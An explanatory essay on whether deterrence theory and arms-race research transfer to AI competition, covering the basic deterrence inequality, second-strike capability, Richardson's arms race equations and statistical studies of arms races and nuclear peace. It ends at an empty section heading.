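# Does deterrence theory transfer to AI arms races, and how could its claims be tested?

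## What does deterrence theory claim, and which AI rivalries might it apply to?

Deterrence theory is a body of work in international relations about how one state can keep another from attacking, or from taking some other step the first state fears, by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. American strategists built most of the theory after 1945 to make sense of nuclear weapons. Officials now use the same vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, for instance, presents AI as essential to "reestablishing deterrence". Whether the theory applies to AI depends on how much of it rested on features specific to nuclear weapons and the Cold War. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, found it still useful for newer nuclear problems, but found that its implications vary with the conditions.

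### The basic inequality

A challenger is considering some act, say seizing a neighbour's island. The act is worth G to the challenger, compared with leaving things as they are. A defender has threatened a response that would cost the challenger C, and the challenger puts the chance of that response at q. The challenger holds back when

G < qC

With G = 10 and C = 200, the threat works if q is above 10/200, or 5%. If C rises to 2,000, q need only exceed 0.5%. Nuclear weapons seemed to make deterrence easy largely because even a doubtful threat may be enough when the punishment is the loss of one's cities.

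All three quantities are the challenger's beliefs. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the same formula in words and collected cases in which a defender had misjudged one of its terms. Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, so q was close to one, but many of them expected a limited war and then a settlement, so C was small. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats to North Vietnam believable, but the problem was G, because the North wanted reunification enough to fight the war the Americans were threatening. Theodore Roosevelt once warned the two sides in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if anyone raided American property. Both sides thought an intervention would help them, so C was negative and they started raiding.

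Glenn Snyder, a political scientist, distinguished threats of punishment, which raise C by inflicting pain in return, from threats of denial, which lower the expected G by making the act fail. If the challenger in the example thinks its landing has an even chance of failing, its expected gain drops from 10 to 5, and q need only exceed 2.5%.

A threat must also come with a promise that the target will be left alone if it complies, and the target must believe it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) treats conflict and common interest as parts of one structure, since enemies who want different things may both want to avoid a war. If the target thinks there is a chance r that the blow will come even if it holds back, then holding back reduces its expected harm by only (q − r)C, where q is the chance of the blow if it acts and C is the harm the blow would do.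 If q had to exceed 5% when r was zero, it must exceed 8% when r is 3%.

Deterrence is the use of threats to prevent an act. It is one of two forms of coercion, and the other uses threats to compel an act. The act that would trigger the threatened response is called the red line. General deterrence keeps a rival from starting a challenge, while immediate deterrence stops a challenge the rival has already threatened.

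### Credibility, second strikes and two kinds of stability

Credibility is q, the probability the target assigns to the defender carrying out the threat if its condition is met. Nuclear threats have a well-known credibility problem, because once a first strike has destroyed a country's cities, firing back saves nobody. Bernard Brodie, who had argued in 1946 that the main job of armed forces was now to avert wars, accepted this in 1959, writing that the enemy "must expect us to be vindictive and irrational". Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, quotes the line as a sign that the classical theory is logically inconsistent, since it needs leaders to be rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. The inequality partly answers this objection. At C = 200, a rational challenger need not think retaliation likely, only that its chance is greater than one in twenty. But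 the theory still has to explain why a challenger would believe even that, and Schelling spent much of his career on possible explanations: commitments that are hard to back out of, and risks that neither side fully controls.

Even a vengeful defender needs weapons left to retaliate with. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacked the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel out. One journalist had written that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet force of ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter, then an analyst at the research institute RAND, put a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack at about one in a million, even with the planes dispersed and sheltered. What deters is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and Wohlstetter listed six hurdles on the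 way to it. The force must

1. run safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the attack,
3. receive a decision to retaliate,
4. reach enemy territory,
5. get past air defences, and
6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so if a weapon had an 80% chance at each of the last five (an invented figure), only about a third of the force would clear all five.

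If both sides clear all six, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* dates the start of MAD to 1968, after an American monopoly, a "delicate balance" in the 1950s and a period of American superiority. The exact years are arguable, but on this dating MAD began more than twenty years into the nuclear age.

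Building a second-strike force can alarm a rival. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, which Jervis called the security dilemma in 1978. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on it, and the result was more suffering on both sides and no great advantage to either. Wohlstetter noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a nuclear force able to blunt a badly planned attack might look like one meant to strike first, unless it was paired with a very strong second-strike capability.

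"Stability" has two meanings in this literature, and a rivalry can have one kind without the other. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure on either side, during a crisis, to strike first for fear of being struck. An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side responds to the other, and it is stable when neither feels driven to keep building. Two states that launch more missile submarines every year are racing, but neither has much reason to strike first because neither can find the other's submarines. If two states instead freeze their forces at a hundred bombers each, all on open airfields, the race has ended, but a crisis would be very dangerous because whoever struck first could destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Such a strike would be preemptive, meant to forestall an attack the striker thinks is imminent. A preventive attack comes earlier and is meant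 to keep a rival from becoming stronger.

### Three waves of scholarship, then two more

Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, divided deterrence theory into three waves. The first came from early nuclear thinkers, including Brodie, just after the Second World War. In the 1950s and 1960s, second-wave theorists, most notably Schelling, used simple game theory to work out how threats and commitments operate. In the 1970s, third-wave scholars used the historical record to study when and how deterrence had failed. They concluded that their predecessors had put too much weight on commitment and too little on how much each side cared about the issue in dispute. Jervis considered deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but complained that nobody could tell where it stopped applying.

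The third wave has its own problem, a selection effect, which distorts its findings because the observed cases are not a random sample of all cases. A crisis is by definition a case in which general deterrence has already failed, while a challenger who never acts leaves historians little evidence. This weakens the argument of confident critics such as Lebow, who holds that deterrence is by its nature a seriously flawed strategy, but it doesn't show that deterrence works. The Strategy Bridge quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's verdict on the Cold War, that deterrence seemed to work "maybe better in practice than in theory".

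*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes a fourth wave of deterrence theory, on terrorists and "rogue" states after 2001, and an emerging fifth wave on cyberspace and AI.

### Three rivalries under one name

Lonergan's first point about the fifth wave is that neither "deterrence" nor "military AI" is a single thing. Commentators often treat three rivalries as one, though they differ in nearly every factor in the inequality.

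| Rivalry | Target of the threat | Act to prevent | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inside nuclear forces | A nuclear-armed state | A first strike, nuclear or not, on the other side's nuclear forces | Nuclear retaliation (punishment) |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | A state weighing an invasion or other conventional attack | The attack, or a particular use of the weapons | Large numbers of cheap machines that make the attack fail (mostly denial) |
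| The race to superintelligence | A government or a company | Building the system at all | Sabotage or other pressure on the project (mostly denial) |

Deterrence theory needs the least change to fit the nuclear rivalry. The act and the threat are the ones Wohlstetter wrote about, and AI changes the odds of clearing the hurdles to retaliation. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, expects AI to make it faster and cheaper to hunt for mobile missiles and submarines, and to help attackers break into the networks that carry launch orders. The introduction to a 2026 roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker using only non-nuclear means might bet on the victim hesitating to answer with nuclear ones. Either effect would lower q. By contrast, Edward Geist, in Lonergan's account, thinks AI may do more to hide forces than to find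 them, creating a "fog of war machine" that leaves retaliatory forces as safe as before.

Automated command raises a separate worry about human control, in which a person rather than a machine decides whether to use force. A person nominally in charge may still defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement.

Autonomous conventional weapons are difficult to use for deterrence because, while a defender can put missiles on display, it cannot easily show a challenger what its software can do without revealing how to defeat it. Lonergan also points out that a threat may be more credible if machines will carry it out without further orders, but if nobody can call them off, the promise to spare a rival who complies is less credible. Red lines are hard to draw too, since the United States and China have struggled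 even to agree on what human control of a weapon means. She still thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more feasible than deterring its development.

The third rivalry is over the development of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Here the act to prevent is the project itself, as in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Lonergan doubts that anyone can issue a clear threat against a system nobody can yet describe, with no reliable sign of when a rival is close to building it. She suggests that threats to data centres, power supplies and chips may work better, because an AI project cannot do without them. Deterrence is also harder if leaders believe that the winner gets a decisive advantage, because G is then much larger than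 10. If G is 190 and C is still 200, q must exceed 95%.

She also suspects that general deterrence may be harder than immediate deterrence, the reverse of what scholars have traditionally thought. In cyberspace, great powers have largely failed to discourage hacking in general but have done better at discouraging specific attacks. The target is also not always a state. Private firms build most advanced AI, so a threat aimed at a government may not reach the people making the decisions. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers the prior question of whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has built AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.

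### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that the AI competition is not an arms race. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and said the competition didn't meet the definition proposed by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic politics. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 or 25%. Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is a share of spending rather than a growth rate, so it doesn't quite apply Wallace's test, but doubling so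 small an item would hardly change the total. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition".

Others object to the label on different grounds. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, stresses that profit drives the leading firms and that they are not building weapons. RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes the idea of a single finish line and victor.

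Scharre thought the competition carried risks. He called it a security dilemma, said it might become an "arms race in speed", and feared that militaries would skimp on testing if they believed they were in a race. As a warning, he cited the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advised governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race existed.

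The Pentagon took the opposite approach in the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed on 9 January. The phrase "In the AI arms race" appears on the fifth page, in a paragraph about modular software, as though it were beyond dispute. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", "and therefore speed wins". He ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release, listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and judged that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo mentions deterrence once, in a line about an intelligence project meant to turn it from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". None of this makes the competition an arms race in Wallace's sense, though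 it looks much like the corner-cutting Scharre warned about.

The Pentagon has also requested far more money for autonomous warfare. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million, within a total Pentagon request 42% larger than the current year's total. The group would receive nearly 4% of the requested total. Most of its money, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure separate from the annual spending bills. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the reconciliation part of the Pentagon's request at $350 billion out of $1,450 billion. The remaining $1,100 billion would be only about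 8% above the current year's total, assuming the 42% refers to the same total. The United States would therefore pass Wallace's threshold only if Congress approves the reconciliation money.

Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a draft bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee called its total the largest regular defence budget ever in real terms, but noted that it came to 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

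A test based on total spending could also miss an arms race. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, that without the extra money the department would trade expensive weapons for low-cost autonomous ones. That would be a large build-up in autonomous weapons with no jump in the budget. Wallace's definition also requires that a second country's spending surge at the same time, and because of the first country. American budget documents cannot establish that.

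## Could earlier arms races be measured, and did they lead to war?

Wallace could look for the second country's surge in earlier rivalries because both sides' military spending was on record. Spending is only a rough guide to strength, since one country may get more for its money than another, but weapons could also be counted. Military Strategy Magazine describes a British naval law of 1889 that committed the Royal Navy to matching the strength of any two other countries, a commitment that was meaningful only because people could count battleships. *Arms Control and Arms Race* recounts a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to hold their ballistic missile launchers at existing numbers, which also depended on the launchers being countable. The rivals were known states, and they had quarrelled often enough, with and without an arms race beforehand, for scholars to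 compare the outcomes.

People have disagreed about whether arms build-ups lead to war. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, wrote afterwards that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war" (quoted in Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). Deterrence theory gives a reason to expect the opposite, because a stronger defender can do more harm to an attacker.

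### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, began turning Grey's idea into mathematics while serving with an ambulance unit during the war. The model has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, t is time, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much each country's own arms slow its further arming, through what Richardson called fatigue and expense. The constants g and h represent grievances, which push a country to arm even if its rival has no arms. They are negative for a country that is content.

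Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If ab is greater than kl, this balance is stable, meaning that the countries return to it after a disturbance. Roughly, their restraint has to be stronger than their reactions to each other.

Suppose a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10. Then ab is 1, kl is 0.25, and both countries settle at 15/0.75 = 20. At that level, each country's reaction to its rival adds 10 a year, its grievance adds another 10, and the burden of its own arms subtracts 20. If both jump to 30, the yearly change becomes 15 + 10 − 30 = −5, so they cut back.

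Suppose k and l rise to 1.2 and nothing else changes. When both countries are at 20, the reaction adds 24, the grievance adds 10 and the burden subtracts 20, so each country adds 14 a year. When both are at 100, each adds 30 a year. Starting from 20, each would reach about 467 after ten years. The formula now puts the balance point at −50, and the countries are moving away from it.

A runaway race doesn't require hostility. If k and l stay at 1.2 but both countries have goodwill instead of grievances, so that g = h = −10, the balance point moves to 50. The countries disarm if both start below 50 and race if both start above it. They race without any aggressive aim because each reacts more strongly to the other's arms than to the burden of its own, which is an example of the security dilemma. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, Richardson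 suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

Smith notes that three countries may race even if any two of them would be stable alone. For instance, if a = 1 and k = 0.6, any two countries are stable because k² (0.36) is less than a² (1). But if each of the three reacts to both of the others, its total reaction is 1.2 for every unit the other two each hold. This exceeds a, so the race escalates without limit.

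If each country responds only to the gap between the two arsenals, and not to the rival's total, Richardson's equations never produce a runaway arms race. He rejected this version of the model as inadequate because arms races do happen.

Richardson's model does not include a decision to attack. Richardson took runaway arms spending as a sign of coming war, though in principle it could end in bankruptcy instead. He described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Deterrence theory is about leaders who do stop to think, so evidence for Richardson's model would cast some doubt on it.

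### Four points on a line

To test the model, Richardson treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. He assumed that the two sides had the same coefficients (k = l and a = b), which let him add the equations together:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If this is right, a graph of the yearly increase in arms against their combined level should be a straight line. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, also redefined x as threats minus co-operation, so that trade and travel between the alliances offset some of their military spending. The last column below shows how far the four countries' spending exceeded £194 million, where his line reaches zero growth.

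| Year | Combined defence budgets (£ million) | Excess over £194 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 5.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 10.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 20.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 44.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 95.0 |

Five budgets give four yearly increases, and the four points lie very close to a line. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's disbelief at the "marvelously good fit". The line's slope is about 0.73 a year, so k is greater than a and the race is unstable. At that slope, spending in excess of £194 million should roughly double every year, and it did. Richardson read the £194 million as the military spending that goodwill between the alliances could cover. Taken literally, this means cutting £6 million from the 1909 budgets would have started disarmament, which is hard to believe.

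Four data points are very few, and other explanations fit them too. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975) found that a simpler model, in which each side's spending drives its own growth whatever the other side does, could also account for the data. They complained that researchers usually tested only the sum of the two equations and ignored the difference. Under Richardson's simplifications, the gap between the two sides should settle towards a fixed value. In his budget figures, the Franco-Russian lead rose from £31 million in 1909 to £51 million in 1912, then fell to £44 million. That doesn't look much like settling, although Wagner and colleagues judged the data for 1907–14 to be compatible with his model.

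Some build-ups seem to have had domestic causes. War on the Rocks cites interviews with Soviet officials after the Cold War that trace the Soviet build-up mainly to the Military Industrial Commission, a procurement body that political leaders barely controlled. China kept a small nuclear force for decades even though the American and Soviet forces were far larger.

Later researchers fitted versions of the equations to other rivalries, with disappointing results. As Smith explains, they had to choose between spending and warheads as the measure of arms, pick an exchange rate and decide how quickly one country responds to another. A test could fail because of one of those choices, even if the model was right. A researcher who tried enough combinations could also find one that confirmed what they already believed. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable equations of this type.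 The results were more promising for India and Pakistan, whose spending showed signs of a steady action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

### Did races lead to war?

Even if Richardson's model had fit the data perfectly, it would not have shown whether arms races lead to war. Richardson knew that many wars had no arms race before them, and noted that historians mentioned one for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

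Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars if the two sides had been in an arms race. He fitted curves to each power's arms spending to estimate how fast it was changing, built an index from the results, and used it to sort 99 disputes into those with and without an arms race. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82%) and 3 of the 71 without one (4%).

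Other scholars were suspicious of Wallace's results because they were so clean. They could not reproduce his index, and they thought it might also pick up build-ups by only one side. A bigger problem was that Wallace had split each world war into pairs of opponents. Two alliances of three countries make nine pairs, so a single war could count as nine separate confirmations. He also included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war was already under way.

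Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) recoded the cases, using serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 and counting only mutual build-ups as arms races. Only 25% of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them. One of Diehl's tables shows 3 wars in 13 disputes preceded by an arms race (23%) and 9 in 73 disputes without one (12%), a gap that would occur by chance about three times in ten.

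That is weaker evidence against a link than it may seem. With only 13 races in the table, one more race ending in war would have raised the first rate to 31%. The 77% figure is also a poor guide to how dangerous races are. Most disputes had no race before them, so they would account for many of the wars even if races were very dangerous.

The next attempt, *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997), applied the arms race measures of Diehl and another critic, Horn, to more than one set of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant for every combination of measure and dispute set. With Diehl's index and a broader set of major-state disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26%), against 17 of the 204 without one (8%). If the disputes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in 10,000.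 The real probability is higher because many disputes involved the same rivals. Removing the contested world-war pairs made little difference.

Sample also followed the cases that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as arms races without a war, and found that many of the countries involved went to war with each other within five years. This supports her argument only if war was less common in the five years after disputes without an arms race.

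Wallace, Diehl and Sample all began their analyses with disputes, so the selection effect distorts their results too. If an arms race had deterred a rival from starting a dispute, none of the three would have counted it as a success.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided the problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* by starting from rivalries. They identified conventional arms races between pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed, so they could test whether races prevented disputes. They found that both disputes and wars were more likely after a race. Of the four studies, theirs is the strongest evidence against the idea that matching a rival's build-up keeps the peace.

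### After 1945

Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the work to disputes involving smaller states. Over the whole period, mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. After the Second World War, she found no pattern of escalation among major states, and the patterns for the other two groups changed substantially.

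Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, and the India–Pakistan case weakly supports it. But major powers have fought so few wars with each other since 1945 that any correlation would be hard to detect, and other things also changed that year. The pre-1945 figures are not a reliable guide to the risk of war between nuclear-armed rivals.

### Hostility as a common cause

Even where the correlation holds, the race may not have caused the war. Countries that hate or fear each other are more likely to arm and also more likely to fight. Consider a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, half between bitter enemies and half between milder rivals, in which 30% of the bitter disputes and 5% of the mild ones become wars, and arming has no effect. If 80 of the bitter disputes and 20 of the mild ones follow an arms race, 25 of the 100 disputes with a race will become wars, compared with 10 of the 100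 without. Those rates are close to the 26% and 8% that Sample found, even though stopping every arms race in this example would prevent no wars.

Causation can also run in the other direction, since a government that expects a war has good reason to arm for it. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

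Gibler and colleagues studied only pairs of states that were already rivals, which avoids comparing enemies with friends, and used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes. They still found a link between arms races and war. This is only a partial answer, because some rivals are much more hostile than others, and a rivalry can worsen shortly before both sides begin to arm. Researchers also can't tell from military budgets why a government is spending. Nioutsikos, writing on Greece and Turkey, argues that motive turns a mutual build-up into an arms race, and that the difficulty of establishing motives has stalled research on the two countries.

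The same problem applies to the First World War, which inspired Richardson's equations. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that historians no longer explain the war's outbreak simply by arms-race tensions. They also point to militarist culture, fears of national decline and leaders who wanted to direct domestic unrest at other countries. Several of these factors could have encouraged both the military spending and the war.

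In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser adds that arming may be a state's best choice even if it makes war more likely. A country facing an aggressive neighbour might be worse off if it stayed weak. Policymakers need to know how a country that armed would have fared without the build-up, and none of the four studies could observe that.

The later studies showed that Wallace's original figures greatly overstated the danger of arms races, but none found that racing made war less likely. Researchers still don't know whether slowing a race would have prevented any particular war. For these studies, they needed yearly figures for each side's arms and a long list of dated disputes. They would need some equivalent of both to do the same for AI.

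## How can anyone tell whether a deterrent threat worked?

When a deterrent threat works, no attack happens, so researchers have no event to count, whereas those who study arms races can count wars. To credit the threat, an analyst has to show that the challenger meant to attack and gave up because of the threat.

Nye (2023) uses the war in Ukraine to illustrate the difficulty. From December 2021, President Biden warned Russia of severe new sanctions if it invaded, and the threat failed because Russia invaded anyway. Vladimir Putin later made nuclear threats while Western countries were arming Ukraine, and they continued to send arms. But no NATO country sent its army to fight. Putin's threats may have prevented that, or NATO governments may never have intended it. Perkovich (2026) reports in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* that German researchers compiled a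 257-page index of Russia's nuclear statements and the international responses up to June 2023. Even a perfect index could not show what NATO would have done without Putin's threats.

### Fifty-eight crises or ten

*What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) tested the theory on 54 crises between 1900 and 1980. All were cases of extended immediate deterrence, in which one state had threatened another and a third state, the defender, had threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the victim, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Neither a formal alliance nor the overall strategic balance made a systematic difference.

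The two scholars later revised the list to 58 crises and counted 34 successes, or 59%. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth analyzed 58 cases and found that deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, and when it answered the attacker's diplomatic moves and military preparations in kind. These results fit deterrence by denial fairly well.

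Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, another critic of deterrence theory, reviewed most of the same crises in 1990 and accepted only ten as genuine tests. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that this was odd because the two pairs of scholars agreed on the definition of deterrence. They disagreed about what counts as evidence that a state intended to attack. Huth and Russett looked at behaviour, such as public threats and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historical context, and rejected many cases on that basis. They held that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, that nothing showed the Soviet Union planning to attack Turkey in 1947, and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff.

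They counted at most two of the ten remaining cases as successes. The clearest was an American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that this case didn't belong on the list, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to use force.

Lebow and Stein were right in principle that if Iraq was bluffing, the defender's threat prevented nothing. But Huth and Russett's main objection is strong. They had deliberately avoided judging how serious each challenger was, because a fair judgement needs rules written without reference to how the crisis ended, and Lebow and Stein had offered none. In hindsight, a leader who backed down can easily look as if they never meant to attack, and an analyst who infers intent from the outcome will remove successes from the list and keep the failures.

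*Practicing Coercion*, a later reanalysis of both data sets, used formal logic to test which conditions were necessary or sufficient for deterrence to succeed. It concluded that Lebow and Stein's data supported the theory's core hypotheses better than the data collected by the theory's defenders.

Fearon thinks the coding dispute ultimately arises because deterrence theory describes a choice between attacking and not attacking, while real crises involve bargaining. Suppose a defender threatens war but also pushes the country it is protecting to give up a province, and the challenger accepts the province and doesn't attack. The theory has no rule for whether to count this as a success or a failure. A later data set covering 1895 to 1985, described in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, added compromise as a third outcome.

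### Why good threats can look bad

Even perfect coding of crises would leave out the states that were deterred before a crisis began. Imagine 100 states that would each attack a neighbour if nobody threatened them. Eighty are deterred by the likely response and never try. Twenty issue a challenge, and when the defender responds, 8 of them back down and 12 attack. A historian studying only the 20 crises would find a success rate of 40%, although threats had stopped 88 of the 100 states.

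The 88% success rate assumes that all 100 states wanted to attack. If the 80 quiet states had no interest in their neighbours' land, threats stopped only the 8 that backed down in the 20 crises, a success rate of 40%. If those 8 were also bluffing, as Lebow and Stein would suspect, threats stopped nobody. The same 20 crises are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 88%.

Fearon's main argument goes further. When everyone expects a defender to fight, only very determined challengers will start a crisis, and they are the hardest to stop. When a defender's commitment looks doubtful, opportunists try their luck and then retreat at the first sign of resistance. Some invented figures show the effect:

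| | Commitment widely believed | Commitment widely doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Never try | 90 | 40 |
| Try, then back down | 2 | 36 |
| Attack | 8 | 24 |
| Success rate in observed crises | 20% | 60% |
| Share deterred overall | 92% | 76% |

The more credible defender suffers a third as many attacks, but looks three times worse in a study of crises.

Fearon illustrates this with two German decisions. Germany made inquiries in Washington, concluded that the United States was very unlikely to resist, and in 1903 sent gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts. Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Historians still argue over whether these amounted to a real threat, yet Germany accepted arbitration. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia even though its chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, privately thought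 Russia was about as likely to fight as to stay out. When Russia mobilised, German leaders had little doubt that it would fight, but they had accepted that risk before the crisis began, and they went ahead.

On this account, deterrence theory should lead us to expect the low success rate that Lebow and Stein found, because they kept the cases with the most credible threats, which also had the most determined challengers. This answers their criticism but makes the theory harder to refute, since its supporters can explain either a high or a low success rate.

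Fearon makes one testable prediction, that deterrence should fail more often once a crisis has started if something visible beforehand, such as an alliance, had strengthened general deterrence. Huth and Russett's results don't fit this well. Alliances made no systematic difference, and deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defender. However, a defender can move troops during a crisis, so the local balance may not have been visible beforehand. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett later tested hypotheses from deterrence theory on 97 confrontations between great powers from 1816 to 1984. They reported considerable support for the hypotheses, but studied only confrontations that had already begun.

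### Do nuclear weapons prevent war?

Researchers can get around the selection effect by starting with pairs of states instead of crises, as Gibler and colleagues did for arms races. Rauchhaus (2009) did this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* and found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. Rauchhaus also found support for the stability–instability paradox, the idea that two nuclear-armed states avoid all-out war but feel freer to fight on a smaller scale.

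In these statistics, two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. If an ordinary pair of rivals had a 1% chance of war each year, a nuclear-armed pair would fight about once in 270 million years. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller (2013) reran Rauchhaus's analysis and traced the figure to a computational error. Their full article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), uses methods they considered more suitable and reports that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They were not significantly more or less prone to small clashes either, which counts against the paradox. Bell and Miller stress that nuclear powers have other reasons to avoid war with each other. Most are not neighbours, and even a conventional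 war between great powers would be terribly destructive.

"Not significantly less likely" is a weaker claim than "equally likely". As with arms races after 1945, there are so few cases that a large real effect could go undetected.

Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed states got into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones, apparently because their interests expanded and brought them into conflict with new opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) challenges that result because Bell and Miller pooled all pairs of states, however different, in one analysis. It handles those differences in other ways and finds that the emboldening effect is not robust, but that nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the target of a military dispute. The latter finding is consistent with Beardsley and Asal's *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), which studied all international crises from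 1945 to 2000 and allowed for two kinds of selection. It found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained about turning to violence, though nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Scholars disagree about Kargil. Some think the new weapons emboldened Pakistan for a time, while War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that they did not. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists five more militarised crises between India and Pakistan, in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war. But both countries have good reasons to avoid such a war even without nuclear weapons, so these crises alone cannot show how much the weapons helped to prevent one.

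### Can nuclear weapons compel?

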